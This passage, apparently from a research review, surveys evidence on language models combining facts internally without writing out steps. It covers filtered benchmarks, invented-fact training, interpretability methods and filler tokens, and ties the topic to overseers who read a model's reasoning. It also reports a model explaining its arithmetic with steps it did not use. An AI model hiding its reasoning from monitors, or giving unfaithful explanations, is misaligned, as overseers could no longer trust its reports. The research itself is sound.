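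*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* also found this gap in newer models, and on a wider range of tasks than questions about celebrities. These include giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, and adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result.

### How a score can be too high or too low

A model can get a two-hop question right without combining the two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the ...". The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name and her country appear together in many texts, and a model could produce the answer from that association. It could also ignore her name, since "United States" is a likely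 way to complete any sentence that breaks off at "the country of".

Yang and colleagues checked how many of Press and colleagues' celebrity questions a model might answer from a direct association between the celebrity and the answer. They searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and found at least one document containing both for 85% of the questions, and for 100% of those about the capital of a celebrity's country. The same search would also find such documents for the Imagine question. A model may not have used the association, but because it could have, a correct answer is poor evidence of two-hop reasoning.

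Researchers can rule out such associations by teaching a model invented facts that no existing text mentions, but this test may underestimate the model's ability. Models normally learn a fact from many texts over a long period of training. A model that learns invented facts during a short period of extra training may be unable to use them as it uses the rest of its knowledge, so a low score may result from how the facts were taught.

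### Russ, Hay and the city of Showing

Balesni and colleagues ran into both problems with invented facts. They made up 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. Each prompt began with a statement that the questions were about fictional characters from the "Spouses" saga. The table shows the four kinds of question and answer.

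| Question | Instruction | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Russ married to? | "Answer the following question." | Russ is married to Hay. |
| In which city was Hay born? | "Answer the following question." | Hay was born in Showing. |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? | "Answer the following question step by step." | The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing. |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? | "Answer the following question directly, without any other text before or after your answer." | Showing |

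For 450 of the triplets, the models trained on all four kinds, so they practiced answering two-hop questions both with and without steps. For the other 243, they trained only on the two single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 wordings of every question, the training set had 68,580 pairs of questions and answers.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without steps, all four scored no better than chance. A model can answer wrongly and still give the right answer a raised probability, so the researchers also checked how much probability Llama and Qwen gave to the correct city. It was about the same as for a city taken at random from the answers to other questions, so this test gave no evidence that the models had made any progress towards the answer.

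One possible cause is where the model stores its facts. If it looks up Russ's spouse in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it finds the name Hay too late to use it in the same pass. Balesni and colleagues tried to prevent this in Llama 3 8B by controlling which layers could change during training. They trained only the first dozen or so layers on who was married to whom, and only the next dozen on who was born where. They then trained the model on two-hop questions with all layers free to change. Accuracy without written steps stayed near zero. This result is not very surprising, because if facts landed in layers at random, about half of the pairs would already be in the right order. Storage order alone would then predict a score of around 50%, not zero.

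A second attempt rewarded the model during training for representing the spouse's name internally while it read the question. It learned to do this for the questions it trained on, but not for new ones, and its answers did not improve.

### When invented facts do combine

Llama 3 8B did answer some of the new two-hop questions correctly without writing out steps when the two facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document. This is not clear evidence of reasoning, because the model can learn to connect Russ and Showing directly if they keep appearing in the same document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this may have happened.

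Without extra training, the model also answered some questions correctly when the prompt contained the facts. The researchers listed the facts for the relevant triplet and ten other triplets in random order. The model had never seen the names connected before, so it had to work out from the list which city was linked to Russ's spouse.

The most informative test combined an invented fact with a real one. One of 17 small datasets taught Llama 3 8B that the favorite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. The model's original training had already taught it that Martin Odersky created Scala. The researchers then asked it for the creator, release year and other properties of Nadia's favorite language.

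Across the 17 datasets, the model recalled the invented facts over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out steps. Given its recall of the real facts, 65% is a more sensible ceiling than 100%, and the model reached about three-tenths of that. Some of the datasets may contain clues. In one, the invented fact is a person's country of birth, and a surname like Virtanen suggests Finland. But the name Nadia doesn't suggest Scala, and no text from before the experiment could have connected her with Odersky. Balesni and colleagues take these results as definitive evidence that language models can do two-hop reasoning internally, and for at least some of the questions it is hard to see another explanation.

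### Why the second fact matters more

Oddly, a model can combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty arises because the bridge entity has to serve as both an output and an input. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but to find Hay's birthplace it needs "Hay" as an input. An internal representation that is good for producing the word may be useless for looking something up. A written chain of thought avoids the problem because the model reads the name back as ordinary text. This explanation doesn't account for why a real second fact helps, and the researchers left that question open.

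Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an answer from a much simpler setting in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about made-up symbols. The training data included every individual fact, but two-hop questions for only some of them. They then tested the model on new combinations of facts.

| First fact practiced in two-hop questions | Second fact practiced in two-hop questions | Result on new combinations |
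|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Succeeds after long training |
| No | Yes | Improves later in training |
| Yes | No | Fails |
| No | No | Fails |

Whether the model succeeded depended only on the second fact. When the model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers can look up the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers look up the first fact, so the upper layers have to look up the second. They can do this only for facts they have been trained to look up. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by giving the upper layers extra training on the facts they couldn't look up, still one fact at a time, which greatly improved the two failing cases.

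This fits the results with invented facts well. The models had never been asked where Russ's spouse was born, or any other question with Hay's birthplace as its second half, so the case corresponds to the bottom row. The creator of Scala is a different case because ordinary text often mentions a programming language indirectly and then says something about it, which would give a model the training it needs. The explanation is still tentative, because an eight-layer model trained on symbols is very different from Llama 3 8B, and it is hard to check how often a real fact served as a second hop in pretraining.

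### Real facts with the shortcuts removed

Tests with invented facts can show that models have this ability, but not how well they combine facts learned in ordinary training. To measure this, Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 questions about real people, universities and cities. They kept a question only if its starting item and its answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections. They could not search the private training data of commercial models, so they also searched for the pairs on the web with Google, and the main result held up.

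They also removed questions that a model could guess, meaning those it still answered correctly when "the person" replaced the name in the prompt. Replies that mentioned the bridge entity or listed several possible answers didn't count either. The score is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model knows both facts. In the earlier example with 60 known pairs and 24 correct answers, it would be 40%.

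Of the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o got the most questions right, and both were far better with some bridge entities than with others.

| Bridge entity | Example | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | The national anthem of the country where a given university is located | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born | 6.7% | 5.7% |
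| All questions | | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are a poor measure of how these models perform in general, because years are the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, and 4,484 questions ask for a Nobel laureate in someone's birth year. The filter caused this imbalance, because people and places often appear in the same document as facts about their country, but rarely with the literature prize of a particular year. Only 166 questions have a country as the bridge, so the high scores on those questions come from a small sample. With an equal number of each kind of question, the same two models would have scored around 45% overall.

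Yang and colleagues speculate that models see facts about countries together, or already combined, more often during training. That would be the kind of practice Zhang and colleagues found necessary. Another, simpler reason may be that a university's name can hint at its country, even after the researchers removed obvious cases such as the University of Washington, while a person's name gives almost no clue to their exact birth year.

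When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it scored 92.8% overall, and its accuracy depended much less on the kind of bridge entity. It therefore had no trouble combining a birth year with a Nobel laureate once it had written down the year. On a similar set of questions that had not been filtered to remove shortcuts, models scored about three times as high on average.

The cleanest evidence in the paper comes from a weaker model, OLMo 7B. Its training data is fully public, so the researchers could confirm that certain starting items and answers never appeared together in it. They tested 557 versions of the model saved during its training. At some point in training, the model could recall both facts behind 110 two-hop questions that it was unlikely to answer by guessing, and it answered 13 of those questions correctly. In 12 of those 13 cases, it learned both single facts before it could combine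 them. One of these questions was about the anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located, the Philippines.

### Chains of numbers

A dataset from December 2025 avoids shortcuts by connecting unrelated facts. The first fact in each question is a number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which a famous person died or a state's seats in the House of Representatives. That number is then used to find a second fact. For example, one question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, and the 1937 winner was Roger Martin du Gard. A text about rubidium is very unlikely to mention him.

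Other questions ask which element has a certain atomic number or which state was the 35th to join the union. A three-hop question adds another fact at the end, such as the state's motto or the prizewinner's birth year. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first, so lack of knowledge can't explain much of how models performed when they had to answer immediately.

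Without writing the intermediate steps, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9% with the best of several prompts. Adding filler tokens between the question and the answer raised the stronger models' scores considerably, but every model still scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

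The Gemini figures need some caution because developers can't switch off that model's reasoning. The tester discouraged it with a prefill and 20 solved examples, limited replies to 20 tokens, and counted a reply as wrong if it came back with any reasoning. The model might still have reasoned in some cases without the service reporting it, which would make the scores too high. The tester put the chance of a serious overestimate at a little under 10%. Hidden reasoning is less likely because allowing longer replies barely changed the scores, and a model that was reasoning should not have failed on four-hop questions. The unusual prompt could also have made the scores too low.

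A score on two-hop questions also depends partly on how readily a model recalls the particular facts in the test, even if it answers correctly when asked for each one directly. When the tester used only better-known facts, such as those about states and elements, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions with filler tokens rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, possibly because it is unusually good at recalling award winners and the new set had no facts about them.

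Two further questions show that the difficulty comes more from having to take steps in order than from the number of facts. The first asks the model to add uranium's atomic number, 92, to Euler's age at death, 76. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The model can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them. The second asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (lead, number 82). This sum is easier, but the model can't start looking for the element until it has finished adding. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20% of the time without filler tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

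Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found a similar pattern in small models they trained from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers a model needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, while the training data it needed grew exponentially. If large models behave the same way, each additional hop should be much harder to learn than the one before.

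### GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, the limit on what models could answer without writing the middle step had changed. Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions, most of them written for the test so that the models could not have seen them in training. Subramani told them not to reason and to "emit the final answer on your very first token". OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 replies from each model.

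In one series of questions, accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. In the shortest version, the model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each longer version replaces a name with a description.

| Where the chain starts | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
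| The last national capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, through the city where Einstein was born | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. The lower scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Most surnames have four to ten letters, so a model that knew only to count a surname's letters would be right about one time in seven. Astra answered 4 of 20 correctly (20%) on the longest version, which is not much better. Its scores of 62% and 70% are far above the guessing rate, but they come from repeated attempts at the same few questions and may not hold for others. The test is informal, as Subramani says, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions.

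It isn't clear why Astra is so much better. According to a press report, the model runs the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, treats the report as unconfirmed and says the journalist may have meant another technique. Reusing layers would add computation before each token, but so would making a model larger.

Reusing layers could help with two-hop questions because a fact stored in an early layer would become available again on the second run, after the model had found the bridge entity. Subramani favors this explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested it by making the bottom and top halves of their small model share weights. The model then succeeded in all four cases in their experiment, including the two where it had always failed. This result makes the explanation plausible for Astra but doesn't confirm it. According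 to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to repeated layers.

### Facts in the prompt and facts from memory

All of these chains require the model to recall facts, and they are much easier to follow when the prompt contains those facts. The December 2025 test included a version with lookup tables that listed every possible answer for each step. For a question about the physics prize, the table began with Röntgen for 1901 and Rayleigh for 1904. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables several times, Claude Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions when it had to recall the same kinds of facts.

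The difference probably comes from where the facts are. A fact learned in training may sit in a layer that the model has already passed by the time it needs the fact, as with Hay's birthplace. Text in the prompt is available at every layer, so once the model has the first result, the next layer can search the earlier positions for a matching entry, whatever the order of the tables. The lookup task is also simpler, because the model only has to match a string of characters and doesn't need to know anything about physics or Nobel Prizes.

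However, supplying the facts in the prompt is not always enough. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on a trillion tokens of text, and gave them a short two-hop problem. The prompt states the birth years of three people and then says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

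Nearly all the models scored within five points of that, although they could repeat a birth year stated in a similar prompt at least 99% of the time. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

Llama 3 8B is about the same size, and it had some success with invented facts in the prompt. The most obvious difference is training. The Llama 3 series learned from roughly 15 times as much text, and the version that Balesni and colleagues used was also trained further to follow instructions. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining, and expects that larger models trained on more data may well learn the skill. Models therefore learn to find a fact in the prompt early, but learn to use it to find another fact much later, even when the prompt contains all the facts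 they need.

Current models do much better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a set of tests in which models had to answer without a chain of thought, includes a task called n-hop lookup, which, judging by its name, gives the model the links to follow. GPT-5.5 got 63% right. Astra got all 1,000 questions right, including chains of ten hops. In Subramani's test, where it had to recall the facts itself, Astra could follow chains about half as long.

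The distinction matters for oversight, which is why Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions. They acknowledge as a limit of their experiments that a model planning something harmful would often have the relevant facts in its instructions or in the files it was working on, or would know them well enough to recall them easily. Tests with obscure trivia could therefore make a model look more dependent on written steps than it would be in those situations. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing directly whether a model can carry out a harmful task while another model reads its reasoning.

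## What happens inside the model when it answers at once

A correct forced answer to a well-filtered two-hop question is good evidence that the model combined two facts. It doesn't show where in the network the model identified the bridge entity, or why it fails on other questions even though it knows both facts. To find out, researchers read the model's hidden states and change them while it runs.

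### Reading, probing and swapping hidden states

The simplest tool, the logit lens, turns a hidden state from an earlier layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It uses the conversion that the model normally applies only to the vector from its last layer. If "John" gets a high score at layer 20 on the last token of "the performer of Imagine", the vector there resembles one that would make the model write "John". The lens can miss information, because earlier layers may represent it in a form that this conversion doesn't pick up.

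A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's hidden states. To test whether a model represents the nationality of a song's performer, they could collect hidden states from questions about many songs and label each one "British" or "not British". A linear probe learns a weight for every number in the hidden state and predicts "British" when the weighted sum is high enough. If the probe also works on new songs, the hidden states contain information about nationality, or about something correlated with it, such as the song's decade. Researchers can check for such a correlation by training a control probe on labels that reflect only the suspected correlated feature.

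In activation patching, researchers save a hidden state from one run and overwrite a hidden state in another run with it. They might save the state at the end of "the performer of Superstition" and insert it at the end of "the performer of Imagine" in the question about the spouse. If the model then names someone Stevie Wonder married, the inserted state caused the change, because nothing else was changed.

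The logit lens and probes show that a researcher can extract information from a hidden state, but not that the model's later layers use it. For example, after reading "the performer of Imagine", a model may represent John Lennon only because his name is a likely next word. It could still produce "Yoko Ono" from a direct association with the song. Patching shows that the later layers can use the information, but researchers have to alter the run to show this, and the model may get its answer another way in an ordinary run.

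### Stronger evidence for the first hop than for the second

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* reports separate tests of the two hops in Llama 2 models of three sizes, on 45,595 prompts of 52 types. For the first hop, the researchers applied the logit lens at the last token of a description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'". They defined the recall score as the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or the relation to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model identifies the singer, the score should usually be higher with the original description.

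The second test measures whether the model uses the name. If the model reaches its answer through the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" should produce nearly the same output probabilities as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The researchers calculated whether a tiny change to the hidden state, in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, would bring the two sets of probabilities closer.

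The table shows how often each test gave the expected result, at whichever layer gave the highest figure. Chance is 50% in every row.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence is fairly good for the first hop but weak for the second, and only the first-hop evidence gets stronger in larger models. The second test also counts any increase in similarity as a success, however small, so passing it doesn't mean the bridge entity had much influence on the answer.

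In the smallest model, both hops gave the expected result on up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. This adds little to the separate results, because if 71% of prompts pass one test, 64% pass the other and the two are unrelated, about 45% will pass both.

The results behind these averages differ widely by type of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types gave strong evidence of both hops. One type, which asks for the national anthem of a country identified by its president, did so in all three models. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' later tests of finished answers, in which models did far better when the bridge entity was a country than a year. The figures may be too low overall, because the tests follow one layer at a time and a model could spread the computation over several.

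### When the first hop finishes too late

Biran and colleagues compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong even though it had learned both facts. Instead of the logit lens, they used Patchscopes, a form of patching in which the model generates a description of a hidden state. They took a state from the two-hop question and inserted it into a second prompt, in place of a final "x". The rest of this prompt lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", so the model continues by naming and describing whatever the inserted state represents. Patchscopes often found the bridge entity in early layers where the logit lens did not.

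In the Imagine question, the researchers looked at two positions, the word "Imagine" and the last word of the prompt. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly and the bridge entity's name could be read, the name first appeared at "Imagine" around layer 9 on average. The final answer first appeared at the last position around layer 13 or 14. To test whether information passed from "Imagine" to the last position, they blocked the last position from drawing on "Imagine" for seven layers at a time and checked whether the model still answered correctly. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last position. At least one of these two checks detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of correct cases, depending on the model.

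This order suggests that some failures happen because the model finds the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact. This is the storage problem that Balesni and colleagues tried to prevent with Russ and Hay. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer, so that it went through some of the layers a second time.

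The table gives the results at the position of "Imagine". The last column shows the share of wrong answers that back-patching corrected.

| Model | Bridge entity found, right answers | Bridge entity found, wrong answers | Average first layer, right / wrong | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 39% |
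| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 63% |

In three of the six models, the bridge entity was about as easy to find when the model got the question wrong as when it got it right. A researcher can therefore decode information that doesn't lead the model to the answer. The method also missed the bridge entity in more than half of the cases that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, so failing to find an entity doesn't show that it is absent.

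The timing alone gives only modest support to the idea that the first hop finishes too late. In four of the models, the bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later when the answer was wrong. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

Back-patching is a more direct test, but its 66% figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of errors that a second pass through the layers could fix. Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any combination of a later and an earlier layer gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, and the researchers picked the successful one by comparing the outputs with the known answer. With so many attempts, some of the corrections may be luck.

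Luck wouldn't easily explain the pattern among the successful combinations. At the last position in Llama 2 13B, back-patching worked best when it moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, where a result computed late would need to go. The small model that Zhang and colleagues trained with repeated layers supports the same explanation. It also avoids the selection problem, because they chose which layers to repeat before they tested it.

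### The capital of the state containing Dallas

With all of these tools, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that can reveal intermediate steps nobody had guessed, and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

A single unit inside a language model typically does several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, made of 30 million features. Only a few features are active on any given text, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 5. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced each other and the answer. They then removed the weak links and manually grouped features with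 similar meanings. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps from prompt to answer.

The first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, these features raise the probability of "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also describes a link from Dallas to "Austin" that doesn't pass through Texas. The model therefore seems to use both two-step reasoning and a shortcut on the same question.

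The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. They also ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The same substitution worked with other places.

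| Features activated in place of Texas | Strength | Model's top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is much better evidence of two-step reasoning than finding the word "Texas" in a hidden state. The prompt still mentions Dallas, and no text would give Sacramento as the capital of Dallas's state, so the later layers must have looked up the capital of the substituted state.

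The experiment doesn't show how much the two-step route contributes in an ordinary run. The researchers activated the new features at two to eight times their usual strength and pushed the Texas features well below zero. Changes that large would overwhelm a shortcut that might normally matter more. A model with both routes could also answer correctly if one failed.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

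In the second example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one set of features to estimate the size of the result and another to work out its last digit. The first set combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The second works like a memorized addition table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

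The model uses the same addition table in places that don't look like arithmetic. In a list of academic references, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active there too. When the researchers replaced it with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

They also asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the one-word answer contained the same estimate and addition table as before. The model's explanation was right that the last digit came from 6 and 9, but it left out the estimate and included a carrying step that the researchers did not find.

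Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, through training that didn't require its method to match its explanation. This case shows that a correct answer and a plausible explanation can come from different processes. It doesn't settle whether reasoning that a model writes before its answer is faithful, because here the explanation came after the answer.

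### What the traces leave out

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. They say that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The two traces are therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can work in these ways, but not that it usually does.

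The replacement also doesn't match the original model exactly, and the graph represents the differences as error terms that nobody can interpret, which can hide steps. The replacement could also produce the same result as the original through different steps. Researchers check for this by changing features in the original model, but the technique fixes the values of features up to a chosen layer, so some of these checks would succeed whatever the model was doing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

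The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they can show what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model attended to that position. If a model answers a multiple-choice question by picking out the right option and copying its letter, the graph may show how the letter was copied but not how the option was chosen. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a newer method that adds explanations of attention to the graphs. Anthropic has also released tracing tools that outside researchers can use on small open-weight models, including for questions with several steps.

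### Changing one hidden state before the answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B an answer-only instruction and changed a single hidden state before it wrote anything. Its average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with a chain of thought. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that there is a shorter way to reach this accuracy than a chain of thought.

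Whether that follows depends on how they chose the change, which took five steps for each question:

1. They ran the question with a step-by-step prompt and saved the hidden state at every token of the chain of thought, in a few of the last layers.
2. They ran the same question with the answer-only instruction, once for each saved state. Each time, the saved state replaced the one at the last token of the prompt, and the model then continued as usual.
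3. They compared every resulting answer with the answer key. They labeled a saved state "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" if it was wrong or missing.
4. They averaged the recovering states to get a vector *c*⁺ and the failed states to get *c*⁻, and combined them into a direction, *d* = *c*⁺ − 0.5*c*⁻.
5. They ran the answer-only prompt once more and rotated its last hidden state, *z*, to point along *d* without changing its length. The new state is ‖*z*‖ · *d* / ‖*d*‖.

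The table gives average accuracy, with the average number of tokens the model wrote in parentheses.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instruction | 46% (1) | 52% (1) |
| Chain of thought | 69% (197) | 77% (245) |
| Rotated towards the question's own direction | 85% (19) | 86% (19) |
| Rotated towards the average of its failed states | 9% (4) | 16% (6) |
| Rotated towards the average direction for the task | 46% (8) | 50% (15) |

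The third step uses the correct answer to the same question that the model then has to solve. Suppose a question has two options and the right one is B. Some saved states lead the model to write "A", some lead to "B", and some lead to no clear answer. Selecting states with the answer key keeps the ones that lead to "B", so their average unsurprisingly leads to "B" too. The procedure doesn't require the model to identify the correct option at any point. If the key wrongly listed A, the same procedure would probably produce a direction that leads to "A".

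The comparison of 85% with 69% is therefore unfair. With a chain of thought, the model had only the question, while the rotation also used the answer key, a full chain of thought and an average of about 185 test runs per question at the layer used. The rotation had the same advantage when it led to the right answer on 64% of the 1,867 questions that Llama got wrong both with and without a chain of thought.

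An earlier study, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), shows how much this kind of selection can achieve. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas used the same kind of patching on school math problems, and at least one patch gave the right answer for 99.5% of them. So one successful patch is little evidence that the model had solved the problem. The share of patches that succeed is more informative. It was usually higher in chains that ended in the right answer, and a randomly chosen correct chain had an 82% chance of having a higher share than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

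The answer key is a less likely explanation for the math results, because a model is unlikely to guess the right number by luck. On GSM8K, the rotation raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 86%, about the same as with a chain of thought. But the model no longer answered at once. It wrote 39 tokens on average, often including a short calculation. In one problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. With the answer-only instruction, the model wrote "121". After the rotation, it wrote "add $21 and $50. $21 + $50 = $71".

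That reply is a brief chain of thought, much like the drafts Xu and colleagues asked for. It starts with the $50 already worked out. The model may have calculated that silently, or the number may have come from the saved states, since the model had written "$100 / 2 = $50" in the original chain of thought. Either way, the result isn't evidence that the model can do the whole problem in one forward pass.

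Part of the gain in math probably comes from writing out some of the working. The average direction for a task can't contain the answer to each question, and it didn't improve accuracy overall. But it raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on a set of longer arithmetic expressions, most likely because it led the model to show some working despite the instruction to give only the answer.

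A probe provides the best evidence that recovering states have something in common. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained it to tell recovering states from failed ones, then tested it on new questions without giving it the answers. Given one state of each kind, it scored the recovering one higher 84% of the time in Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. Control probes that could use only a state's position in the chain reached 62% and 55%. Probes also did better than chance on most tasks they had not been trained on.

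However, the probe may partly be detecting whether the model is ready to state an answer, rather than whether it has a correct solution. On Web of Lies, a task with yes-or-no answers, only 13% of Llama's saved states were recovering. If every patch had produced a yes or a no, even random answers would have been right about half the time, so many of the failed states probably led to no readable answer.

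A more useful method would find the right direction for a new question without using its answer or its chain of thought. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried this by training a simple model to predict the direction from the answer-only prompt, but accuracy was the same as without rotation. Their experiments show that a hidden state leading to the right answer exists for most questions, but they don't show that the model can reach it without the written steps.

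## Meaningless tokens before the answer

A tester can make a model process extra tokens before it answers without letting it write any reasoning. These filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, are unrelated to the question. In early experiments, they did not make ordinary language models more accurate. Many newer models do answer more accurately with them, and researchers have begun to find out how.

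### Why filler seemed useless

The dots that Wei and colleagues tried did not improve math scores. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found no gain when they replaced a whole chain of thought with dots. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found no gain from filler for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. A commenter on Sachan's article argued that filler should never help, because a fixed text contains no information about the question and can't store intermediate results.

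A filler dot is the same token every time, but the hidden states at its position differ from question to question because the layers there can draw on the question. Later positions can then use what those layers computed.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found a problem that small transformers solve only with the dots. The input is a list of digit strings, and the model must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, a four-layer model got 66% right when it answered at once, which is close to guessing, and 100% right with dots before the answer.

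A model can solve the problem this way by using each dot to add one pair of strings in one layer and check for a matching third string in the next. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether any dot produced a match. Twelve strings make 66 pairs, which the model can process in parallel.

The models learned to use the dots only with special training, in which half of the examples had the pair sums written out in place of dots. Training on dots alone didn't help. In nearly all runs, it also didn't help to add examples in which later written steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal, Ji and colleagues had earlier obtained gains from a special "pause" token, but mainly in models trained with it since pretraining. Pfau and colleagues expected large language models to learn to use such tokens if ordinary text contained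 enough suitable examples.

### More positions, but no more layers

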